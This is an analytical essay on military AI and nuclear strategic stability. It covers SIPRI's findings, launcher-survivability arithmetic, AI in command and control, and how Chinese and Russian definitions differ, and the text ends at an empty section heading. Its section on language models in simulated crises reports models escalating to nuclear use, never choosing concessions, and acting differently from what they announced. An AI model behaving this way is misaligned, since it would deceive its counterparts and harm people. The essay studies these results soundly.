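# Is "strategic stability" still the right frame for judging military AI in a multipolar nuclear world?

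## What does strategic stability mean, and what did SIPRI conclude about AI?

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear forces (arms race stability). American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s with the Soviet Union as the only opponent in mind. Nine states now have nuclear weapons (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and all nine are investing in military AI. Between 2018 and 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body that studies armaments and arms control, ran a project that used strategic stability to judge how AI might affect nuclear risk.

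### Why a secure second strike is supposed to help

To illustrate the logic with invented numbers, suppose A and B each have 100 missiles with three warheads apiece, all in silos whose positions the other side knows. A aims two warheads at each of B's silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. Each silo then has a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving. The attack uses 67 of A's missiles, leaving A with 33 and B with about four. A might even hope that its missile defences could stop those four.

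B can make the same calculation. In a crisis, B has a reason to fire before A destroys its missiles. A knows this, which gives A a reason to fire even sooner, so war can start even if neither side wants it. In peacetime, B will want more missiles, and because those missiles also threaten A's silos, A will want more too.

If half of B's missiles are instead on submarines that A cannot find, the same attack leaves B with about 52 missiles, enough to devastate A in return. B then has a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A gains nothing by going first, and B can wait out a false alarm. A also has much less reason to build more warheads, because they would not help it find the submarines. Stability depends on survivability, the chance that a weapon or command system escapes destruction in a first strike. The danger comes from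 counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities.

Weapon design matters too. With one warhead per missile, A would have to use its whole force to destroy about 80 of B's silos, and would have no missiles left when facing B's remaining 20. The Obama administration gave a similar reason in 2010 for reducing US land-based missiles to one warhead each.

Counterintuitively, each side should want the other's forces to be safe. Thomas Schelling, the economist who first set out the theory at length in 1960, gives an example in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). He writes that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told the Senate he was pleased the Soviets were making their retaliatory forces invulnerable. When some senators wondered why he would not prefer a vulnerable enemy, McNamara answered that the Soviets would think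 of striking only if they feared being struck.

### From the 1950s to three meanings

Michael Gerson, in the same volume, traces the two halves of the argument to two American books published in 1946. Bernard Brodie held that no victory was worth having if the victim could retaliate in kind. William Borden expected a war in which each side would attack the other's bases, and the first to destroy the other's nuclear forces would win. US officials spent much of the next decade worrying about Borden's war. The United States had 1,169 atomic weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had 120, but officials feared that a surprise attack could destroy the American weapons on the ground.

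The word "stability" came into use late in that decade. Albert Wohlstetter's paper "The Delicate Balance of Terror" circulated at a Washington conference on surprise attack in 1958, and analysts borrowed the term from physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. Following this thinking, the United States kept some bombers in the air at all times. It gave up missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and turned to quick-launching Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles on submarines. The same reasoning lay behind the US–Soviet treaty against missile defences, since a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike.

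Steinbruner (1978), in *National Security and the Concept of Strategic Stability*, complained that analysts measured stability mostly by the vulnerability of weapons, above all land-based missiles, and left out the systems needed to order retaliation. Strategists now call these systems nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They include the people and machines that warn of attack, make decisions and pass on launch orders. Missiles that survive an attack have no deterrent value if orders can't reach them. Steinbruner also found that what makes command systems stable contradicts what the standard definition prescribes for weapons. His point has become more pressing with AI because much of its suggested nuclear use is in NC3.

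The narrow idea became official policy. In their *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990), the two governments committed to seeking agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike", and to discussing how offensive and defensive arms affect each other.

After that, people used the term more widely and less precisely. Edward Warner, a US official at the New START arms control talks, distinguished three uses, according to James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst writing in Colby and Gerson. The narrowest is crisis stability and arms race stability together. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The broadest is a regional or global order in which states live in peace and harmony. A border war between India and Pakistan would end stability in the two broader senses, but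 not in the narrowest if it tempted neither country to use nuclear weapons or build more.

Acton prefers an even narrower definition, which would count a first use as crisis instability only if a state acts from fear that its opponent is about to use nuclear weapons. He also warns against the Cold War habit of reducing the question to what analysts could model, namely silo hardness and missile accuracy, and leaving out panic, bad advice and miscalculation.

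Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the final report of the SIPRI project, used the narrowest of Warner's three senses. They added a precondition that states must be "confident that their adversaries would not be able to undermine" their deterrent. That wording comes from an article by Pavel Podvig, a critic of strategic stability who calls it a myth in the title. The precondition matters because it makes stability depend on states' confidence as well as the incentives in Warner's definition, and a state can lose confidence in weapons that are in fact quite safe.

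### The SIPRI project

Little was public about how nuclear-armed states meant to use AI in their nuclear forces, so SIPRI relied heavily on workshops that brought together AI specialists and people who worked on nuclear weapons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin 2019) describes regional workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019. A transregional workshop in New York followed. Three edited volumes collected the regional views: Vincent Boulanin's on the Euro-Atlantic, Lora Saalman's on East Asia and Petr Topychkanov's on South Asia. The final report, published in June 2020, covered eight nuclear-armed states and left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

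Its findings are therefore mostly structured expert judgement, plus a survey of official documents. Boulanin and colleagues called the exercise "informed speculation" themselves.

They listed five ways in which AI could make a state surer of its deterrent, or make a crisis easier to manage:

1. Faster and more reliable early warning and surveillance.
2. Better protection and maintenance of nuclear weapons and command systems, against cyberattack as well as breakdown.
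3. Delivery systems that are harder to destroy, such as hypersonic weapons and uncrewed submarines.
4. Better simulations and war games for training decision makers.
5. New tools for verifying arms control, for instance software that searches satellite images or seismic records for signs of a nuclear test.

They set these against four destabilising uses, three of which affect different parts of the calculation about A and B. Remote sensing from swarms of autonomous vehicles might find the submarines. Naval experts were very sceptical of this, though less so about watching the narrow waters that submarines must pass through. Non-nuclear strategic strike, with smarter missiles, stealthy drones or cyberattacks, might destroy nuclear forces or their command systems. Missile and area defences might stop whatever survived. Non-nuclear strike also worsens what strategists call entanglement, the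 mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or sensors, so that a conventional attack can threaten nuclear ones.

The fourth use, autonomous nuclear delivery, works differently. A weapon like Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, could restore a weaker state's ability to retaliate, but with less human control over the weapon. This use also overlaps with the third item on the stabilising list, which includes much the same uncrewed and hypersonic vehicles. Surveillance can likewise be stabilising or destabilising, since sensors that warn of an attack can also help to plan one. One list cannot simply be subtracted from the other, and SIPRI did not try to do so.

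They worried at least as much about what an insecure state might do in response. They named five reactions:

- It could join a race for AI capability, and field systems before testing them properly.
- It could modernise or enlarge its nuclear arsenal, an answer that Russians had already discussed openly after the United States announced a new push for military technology in 2014.
- It could change its doctrine. China or India, for example, might give up its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.
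- It could put its nuclear weapons on higher alert, which would leave leaders less time to decide. Workshop participants doubted that AI alone would drive a state to this.
- It could automate retaliation, on the model of the Soviet Union's Perimetr system. The authors thought this unlikely for any major power and easier to imagine for North Korea, and noted that no agreement forbids it.

The first two of these are mainly arms race problems. The others concern crises, where SIPRI used the usual division of escalation into accidental, inadvertent and deliberate. Accidental escalation might begin with a false alarm that officers accept because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. As an example of inadvertent escalation, a participant imagined an underwater sensing drone drifting towards the Russian naval base near Murmansk after its owner, a non-nuclear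 ally, lost control of it and told nobody. Russia raises its alert, and the United States sees this and does the same.

The choice of definition matters for deliberate escalation. Some participants found it credible that a state outclassed in conventional war, partly because of AI, would turn to nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. This is crisis instability under the definition SIPRI chose, but under Acton's only if the state also fears a nuclear attack. Someone who prefers Acton's definition would therefore need another standard to judge one of the project's more plausible dangers.

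### Three inferences and four recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues drew three main inferences, the first being that AI's effect depends on whether it widens or narrows an existing asymmetry between states. Stability declines if the stronger state uses AI to threaten the weaker one's deterrent, but if the weaker state uses AI to catch up, their mutual vulnerability may become more secure. They therefore expected different results in different regions, and there is no general answer within the framework to whether AI is destabilising.

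The next inference is that beliefs about AI can damage stability before anyone deploys it. AI is mostly software, which a rival cannot count from a satellite. A state that expects its opponent's AI to threaten its second strike some day may react now. This follows almost directly from Podvig's words in the definition, and it is probably the project's most useful finding, but it is hard to test because a state that builds more missiles nearly always has other reasons to.

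SIPRI's last conclusion is that AI alone is unlikely to trigger nuclear use. Several other things would have to go wrong together, and in SIPRI's view geopolitical tension, poor communication and bad signalling would matter at least as much as the technology.

SIPRI made four modest recommendations. Governments, companies and researchers should first develop a realistic, shared picture of the risks. States should be more open about their AI strategies, their military uses of AI and the limits they set on it in nuclear forces. They should work together on problems such as AI safety and on uses that benefit everyone. They should also discuss concrete limits, above all a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control. SIPRI admitted that inspectors could verify such a ban only by reading the code, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow.

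### What has dated, and what SIPRI changed

SIPRI forecast in 2020 that the latest advances in AI would not become military capabilities for "many years, if not decades", but within five years Ukraine had used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (SIPRI, 2025) reports that in May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and that one strike hit an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The strike shows how dangerous entanglement can be, though a supersonic missile without AI would have left Pakistan no more time. The episode contradicts the 2020 timetable but tends to support the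 view that AI is one factor among several.

Two other assumptions in the 2020 report look dated. It covered only narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) and treated general AI as science fiction for the foreseeable future. By 2025, SIPRI's researchers were writing about general-purpose language models in military decision support. The 2020 report also said that convincing deepfakes required resources few hostile groups would have, but deepfakes spread during the fighting of May 2025.

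SIPRI still uses the concept of strategic stability but has made it less central. The governance report repeats Warner's narrow definition word for word. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, cites the 2020 report for its definition but includes only the half about crises. Its main subject is escalation from conventional conflict to nuclear use, and it treats the loss of stability as one cause among others. Chernavskikh and Palayer also focus mainly on AI outside nuclear forces, specifically software that advises commanders and autonomy in conventional weapons that could hit nuclear targets. They expect large and varied arsenals to remain survivable in the near term and smaller ones to become more exposed. This repeats the 2020 argument about asymmetry but identifies more clearly who stands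 to lose.

The shift is partly justified, because a commander who trusts a flawed recommendation can start a nuclear crisis even when both sides' forces are secure, and the calculation about A and B doesn't account for that. But a focus on escalation is less useful for explaining why China or Pakistan might be building more weapons in peacetime.

The policy advice has also shifted towards human control, the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly committed to it. They have not agreed what it requires in practice, and some officials from non-nuclear states dislike the phrase "human control" because it might seem to legitimise a human decision to use the weapons. In its governance report, SIPRI proposes that states specify which steps in a nuclear decision must stay in human hands, set up hotlines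 for incidents involving AI, and ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems while none is known to be in service. The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry nuclear as well as conventional warheads, since a state could otherwise claim that its system is conventional.

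## Can AI expose retaliatory forces or distort launch decisions?

Most of the worry behind SIPRI's list of destabilising uses comes from two technical claims. One is that AI will help an attacker find the missile launchers and submarines a state relies on for retaliation. The other is that AI in NC3 will lead people to launch by mistake. The evidence on the first claim comes mostly from physics and satellite prices, and the evidence on the second mostly from experiments and past false alarms.

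### Finding and hitting a mobile missile

Missile silos are already vulnerable, and AI had little to do with it. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, because of better guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's own position. A state that fears a first strike therefore has more reason to hide its missiles, usually by putting them on trucks or submarines.

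Lieber and Press think hiding is getting harder too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and processes their data much faster. Lieber and Press rely mainly on a model of how well such sensors could cover North Korea's roads. They concede in a footnote, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*, that the results don't carry over directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China.

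Fetter and Sankaran (2024) explain in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that an attacker would have to see one of those countries' launchers, recognise it, track it, and hit it before it moves away.

Cameras aren't enough on their own because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which over land occur together about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to be extremely expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that building 21 radar satellites and running them for 20 years would cost $66–95 billion. They could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, with an average response time of seven minutes. Imaging it 75 per cent of the time would have taken 88 satellites.

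Small commercial satellites have changed this, though less than you would expect from their price. The Finnish company ICEYE flies radar satellites that cost $5–10 million each. Each one images about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the CBO's large radar satellites would have, so matching one of those would take about a hundred small satellites and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The CBO estimated that one more large satellite would cost about $1 billion. The bigger gain is that a hundred satellites pass over a given road far more often than one does. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide persistent coverage of the Earth's surface.

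AI matters most for recognition, because there are too many images for human analysts to search. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that combining radar with cameras threatens mobile launchers, since a crew must now hide from both at once. But some disguises work against both. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, of which there were hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. Even when the disguise is less perfect, false alarms are a problem for the attacker. If, for example, 100 launchers were hidden among 200,000 similar lorries and the software wrongly flagged one lorry in a hundred, the attacker would have about 2,000 false targets mixed in with the real ones.

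A state hiding its mobile launchers can use AI as well. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to produce fake radio traffic that is hard to tell from real traffic, and they think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each genuine one. It could also jam radars or cover its launchers in radar-absorbing material. A sensible defender won't reveal all of these measures in peacetime exercises, so the attacker can't know how well its software will work against them. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the search for them as evolving together, which is a reason to distrust any fixed estimate of how easy launchers are to find.

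AI helps least with the last step, hitting a mobile launcher. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a launcher can drive a long way in that time. The attacker could saturate the area, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and several dozen if it can use several roads or leave them. For 100 launchers, that could mean thousands of warheads. The attacker could instead send the missile new coordinates in flight, but the United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the link or even divert the warhead.

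Surveillance is more dangerous before the launchers leave their bases. If state A can see state B's crews getting ready to disperse, A has a reason to strike before they go, and B has a reason to disperse early because it knows A is watching. This is crisis instability in the narrow sense, and it can arise even if A can't track the launchers once they are moving.

### What the odds look like

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a probability p of destroying each of N launchers, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p^N. With 100 launchers and p = 0.9, that chance is about 1 in 38,000, and ten launchers survive on average. With p = 0.99, the chance that none survives rises to 37 per cent, so most of the danger comes from the last few percentage points of p.

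Those points are hard to gain because p is the product of the success rates of all the steps. If seeing, recognising, tracking and hitting each work 90 per cent of the time, p is only 0.66, and about 34 launchers survive. An AI system that made recognition perfect would raise p to 0.73. For p to reach 0.99, every step would have to work about 99.75 per cent of the time.

Under the same formula, a worried defender could add launchers or improve its decoys. Starting from p = 0.99, tripling the force to 300 launchers cuts the chance of losing every launcher from 37 per cent to 5 per cent. Better decoys that lower p to 0.95 cut it to 0.6 per cent with no new missiles. That is mildly encouraging for arms race stability, although Fetter and Sankaran doubt whether governments will feel safe with countermeasures alone. Lieber and Press, in the Belfer Center brief, stress the number of launchers instead,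 arguing that further arms reductions could be destabilising because they leave an attacker with fewer targets.

Treating each launcher's survival as independent is a poor assumption, and AI makes it worse because the same software would probably look for all of them. A disguise that works against the software once may work everywhere, and a telltale feature it has learned may expose the whole force. Suppose the software is equally likely to handle the defender's tricks well, giving the attacker a 0.99 chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, or badly, giving a 0.81 chance. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that no launcher survives is about 18 per cent, compared with 1 in 38,000 if each launcher's survival were independent.

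The attacker also has an even chance of facing about 19 surviving missiles, which should deter almost anyone. But the defender may find an 18 per cent risk of losing all its missiles intolerable and start building more. Under SIPRI's definition, which requires states to be confident in their deterrent, the defender's doubt would already be a loss of stability.

### Submarines and small fleets

If each of two submarines at sea has a 0.9 probability (p) of being lost, both would be lost 81 per cent of the time. To keep the risk of total loss below 1 per cent, a state with two submarines needs p to be below 0.1, while a state with 100 truck-mounted launchers can tolerate a p of 0.95. The comparison is a little unfair because one surviving submarine can do far more damage than one surviving truck, but the small fleet still depends much more on staying hidden.

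Submarines can probably still hide from AI-assisted searches in the open ocean. Some people have suggested that radar satellites could detect the surface waves a submarine makes. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these waves are 10 to 20 centimetres high for a shallow, fast submarine, which a radar might detect if it were already pointed at the right area. The radar's resolution is about ten times worse when it scans wide areas. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would make no detectable waves, so better image recognition wouldn't help find it.

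The stronger reason for concern is that, as Lieber and Press note, the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. Whether any navy could do this now is secret, and Ludvik says the old data don't show how vulnerable submarines are today.

Narrow waters are the bigger problem for small fleets, and SIPRI's naval experts were less sceptical of detection there. If a state has one base and one or two routes to deep water, an attacker has few places to watch and, after detecting a submarine there, only has to keep following it. The losses would also be correlated, since both boats use the same exits and probably share a design. This changes little, because even perfect correlation only raises the risk of losing both from 81 to 90 per cent.

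A high p doesn't by itself make anyone attack. Ludvik writes that it has always been doubtful whether small arsenals could survive a first strike, yet no crisis between a small nuclear power and a much stronger one has ended in a disarming strike. He credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography, none of which the arithmetic above includes.

### AI in nuclear command and control

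The argument about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) depends on whether it involves early warning, decision support, communications or the authority to launch.

The case for AI is strongest in early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of past launches, or detect a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so these would be real improvements.

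Faster analysis might also give leaders more time to decide whether to launch. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a US president who wants to launch land-based missiles before an attack destroys them must decide at least nine minutes before impact. Once radar has confirmed a Russian ballistic missile attack, the president has about 14 minutes to make that decision. If the attack uses a hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies too low for radar to detect early, the president has about two minutes. But the extra time helps only if leaders use it to think, and a military could just as easily use it to plan a faster launch.

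A common objection is that nobody has data on nuclear war to train such a system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes this point and adds that an opponent could manipulate the system's inputs. The lack of data matters less for detecting launches than for interpreting them. Countries test missiles regularly, so software can learn what a launch looks like, but it has no examples of how a nuclear attack begins.

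Stanislav Petrov had to make that second judgement in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported several American missiles. He called it a malfunction because the number was suspiciously small and radars had detected nothing. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, used the case in War on the Rocks in January 2024 to show what human understanding of context adds. The example is not quite as clear as they suggest, because a programmer could have written both of Petrov's reasons as rules, though someone would have had to think of them before the false alarm. The United States already requires both satellites and radar to detect an attack before it launches its silo missiles on warning.

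Decision support raises the problem of automation bias, which RAND's Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn were already discussing in 2018. Scharre and Depp warned that keeping humans in the loop would not be enough. It remains unclear how serious the problem is among soldiers. Samotin (2026), who tested it with a survey experiment, notes that there is little evidence on how militaries actually use AI. Agahi points to the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to help find targets and a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people. She presents the strike as a failure to verify the intelligence behind AI assessments. People have also made such mistakes without AI, but slower targeting gives them more time to catch them.

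A state could use AI to search its own communications systems for weaknesses, and an attacker could use AI to search them too. A hacker might try to create a false warning or block an order to retaliate.

Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although some work continues on NC3 cybersecurity. The department's priorities are planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This lowers the near-term risk from AI in warning and launch systems, but planning and intelligence software can still shape what a leader believes in a crisis.

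A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggested that AI in nuclear command might be destabilising at first and less so once people learn to use it. New technology usually follows this pattern because people learn from use and from mistakes. That learning would be harder in nuclear command, where real crises are rare and a country could tolerate hardly any mistakes.

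### Would automating the launch make threats work?

Very few analysts want to give a machine launch authority. The usual argument for it is that new weapons leave too little time to respond, so only an automatic system can guarantee retaliation. The time pressure is partly real, as the radar figures show, but the speed of hypersonic weapons is not new. Fetter and Sankaran cite modelling by Cameron Tracy and David Wright in which a ballistic missile on a low trajectory arrives two to four minutes sooner than a glide vehicle, and ballistic missiles have existed for 60 years.

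In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) examine a more aggressive motive for handing launch decisions to a computer. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. Because a computer has no fear of dying, a leader who hands it the decision might make the threat more credible, much like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

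They tested this with British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens nuclear strikes if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its forces. Some respondents read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision to launch, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

| Sample | Did automation make the threat more credible? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
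|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, perceived chance of nuclear use 12 points higher | Yes, 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, against 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, with milder wording | Yes | No significant effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39% either way | Yes, support for defying Putin about 9 points lower |

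The results for the members of Parliament don't fit the theory well. It holds that automation works mainly by making the threat more believable, but the members were more willing to back down from an automated threat without finding it any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their own estimates, or may have expected an automated threat to be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, and the theory had already allowed for the second. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tell a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first sample showed both effects.

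The scenario also includes confirmation from British and American intelligence that the system is switched on. In a real crisis, a government would struggle to prove that, and its opponent would have good reason to suspect a bluff. The experiments show that some leaders could be tempted to automate, but they provide much less evidence about whether automation would work.

### Language models in simulated crises

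In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

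Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

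A much larger test produced less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

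Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn would add up to about 28 per cent over a game, still far below what he found. The rest probably comes from the set-up, since his models faced an opponent that also escalated, and his games had winners and losers. Neither study has a human baseline for its own scenarios, so neither can show that the models are more dangerous than people. In an earlier US–China war game that Payne cites, which did compare the two, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

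For decision support, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may matter more than the averages. They put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent the same model gave a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks the model only once therefore cannot know whether it would recommend a nuclear threat again. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

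## Do nuclear-armed states mean the same thing by stability?

Governments mean quite different things by "strategic stability", so they can disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous even when they agree on what it does. US definitions also vary. SIPRI took its narrow definition from a US official, but in 2023 a US congressional commission used a much wider one, which Dmitry Stefanovich quotes in *Стабильная стратегичность* (2026), an essay in a Russian foreign policy journal. Under the commission's definition, two states that could destroy each other have a stable relationship if neither sees a pressing need, or a real opportunity, to gain by force at the other's expense. By that standard, AI that made a conventional war over Taiwan look winnable would be destabilising even if it put nobody's nuclear weapons at risk.

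### China and the fear of a non-nuclear first strike

China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia, and it has promised since 1964 not to use them first. The arms control scholar Wu Riqiang has argued that China deters attack largely because an attacker can't be sure of destroying all its missiles. Better surveillance could reduce that uncertainty. SIPRI cites Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared technology for tracking mobile launchers. In December 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI on sonar data as a way to track Chinese submarines.

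To Beijing, those sensors look like part of a larger system that also includes conventional missiles and missile defences. An American officer can accurately describe each part as non-nuclear or defensive, but a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would force China to choose between losing its deterrent and breaking its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The narrow definition can cover this case if analysts count the incentives that conventional weapons create.

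Western discussions of AI in early warning mostly focus on false alarms. In 2018, Lora Saalman, who edited SIPRI's East Asia volume, drew attention to the opposite fear in China, that its sensors would miss a fast, stealthy attack. The two errors trade off, because a system tuned to catch every faint sign of an attack will usually raise more false alarms.

China is building a network of radars and satellites that could support launching its missiles before an attack lands. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile force colonel, has said the country can react within minutes and retaliate before enemy weapons arrive. SIPRI found no direct evidence of AI in this effort. If China did add AI, Chinese planners could reasonably call the result stabilising, since faster warning protects a small force without adding warheads. But it would also leave much less time to recognise a false alarm.

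The fear that AI could expose nuclear forces isn't confined to states with small arsenals. In May 2024, a report from the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that AI and better sensors might expose American missile submarines, and that the United States should consider truck-mounted missiles as a backup. China is also watching US forces. The same month, its Taijing-4 03 radar satellite, which is thought to carry AI processors for identifying targets, photographed the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia.

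In diplomacy, China uses the term much more broadly. It has proposed "constructive strategic stability" as a basis for relations with the United States, which Stefanovich describes as a framework for the peaceful coexistence of two superpowers. He sees almost no interest in it from the current US administration. Under a definition this broad, even US limits on AI chip exports could count as destabilising, although they give no country an incentive to launch a missile.

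China may avoid the classical version of strategic stability for a political reason. Savelyev (2023) argues in *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense* that a US–Chinese agreement based on it would require Washington to accept China as a strategic equal. Beijing would also have to accept that others could see it as a possible nuclear aggressor, which is awkward for a government that has promised never to strike first.

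### Russia: parity, missile defence and almost everything else

Russia has at least two traditions of thinking about strategic stability. Bogdanov's *Стратегическая стабильность* (2022) explains that Russian military researchers treat stability as rough equality between the two sides' strategic nuclear forces. They compare what each side could do in a first strike, in a launch while enemy missiles are in flight, and in retaliation after an attack.

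Judging stability by equality can produce the opposite verdict on AI from the narrow definition, which is based on incentives to strike first. If AI made Russia and the United States equally good at finding each other's mobile launchers and submarines, their forces would remain roughly equal, but each would have more reason to fire first. If AI instead helped only the United States hide its submarines, neither side would have more reason to fire first, but their forces would be less equal because a Russian first strike would be less effective.

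The other tradition defines stability much more broadly. Russia has long included missile defence, long-range conventional weapons and weapons in space, and Stefanovich notes that its defence ministry sometimes adds terrorism and information warfare. Russia and China also issue joint statements on "global strategic stability", and in May 2025 they used one to criticise Golden Dome, the US plan for a missile shield.

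Ukraine's AI-guided drone attacks on Russian bombers and early-warning radars show why the broad definition appeals to Moscow. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a comparison of nuclear arsenals would leave out these attacks. Under the narrow definition, the attacks matter if they give Russia a reason to use or build nuclear weapons. Nuclear use is at least possible on paper, because Russia's revised doctrine of November 2024 allows a nuclear response to aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed one.

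The broad definition gives negotiators little to work on. Bogdanov complains that such definitions tend to list wishes for international relations rather than measures that demonstrably make deterrence more secure. In his account, the discussion moved towards politics while arms control decayed, and no system of collective security replaced arms control. Stefanovich also finds the narrow definition the most elegant. Russia's official definition is therefore broader than the one some of its specialists would choose.

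Two Russian weapons systems often come up in discussions of AI, although neither depends on modern machine learning. One is Perimetr, often called the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described how it operated. Leaders had to activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the General Staff, officers in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it.

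Yarynich thought Perimetr made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who received an ambiguous warning could turn it on and wait. This argument is reasonable under the narrow definition of stability, but it depends on the sensors working and on officers being willing to doubt them. AI could plausibly make the sensors more reliable and the officers less willing to doubt them.

The other is Poseidon, the nuclear-powered underwater drone, which Vladimir Putin presented in 2018 as one of several answers to US missile defence. It would be a poor weapon for a surprise attack on missile silos, since a 7,000-kilometre voyage at 100 kilometres an hour would take almost three days. Speed hardly matters for retaliation, so Poseidon looks fairly harmless when judged by first-strike incentives. The worry is that Russia might be unable to recall it if the war ended before it arrived, because it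 would have to navigate by itself for days in water that blocks most radio signals.

Savelyev's argument implies that Russia hardly needed such a weapon. He thinks analysts are wrong to call missile defence destabilising, because no defence is perfect and a leader who attacked would have to expect surviving warheads to hit his own capital. This is good reason to doubt that better AI in missile defence would tempt anyone to strike. It is less reassuring about arms races, since a government that thinks an attack very unlikely can still build more missiles to be sure.

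### India and Pakistan

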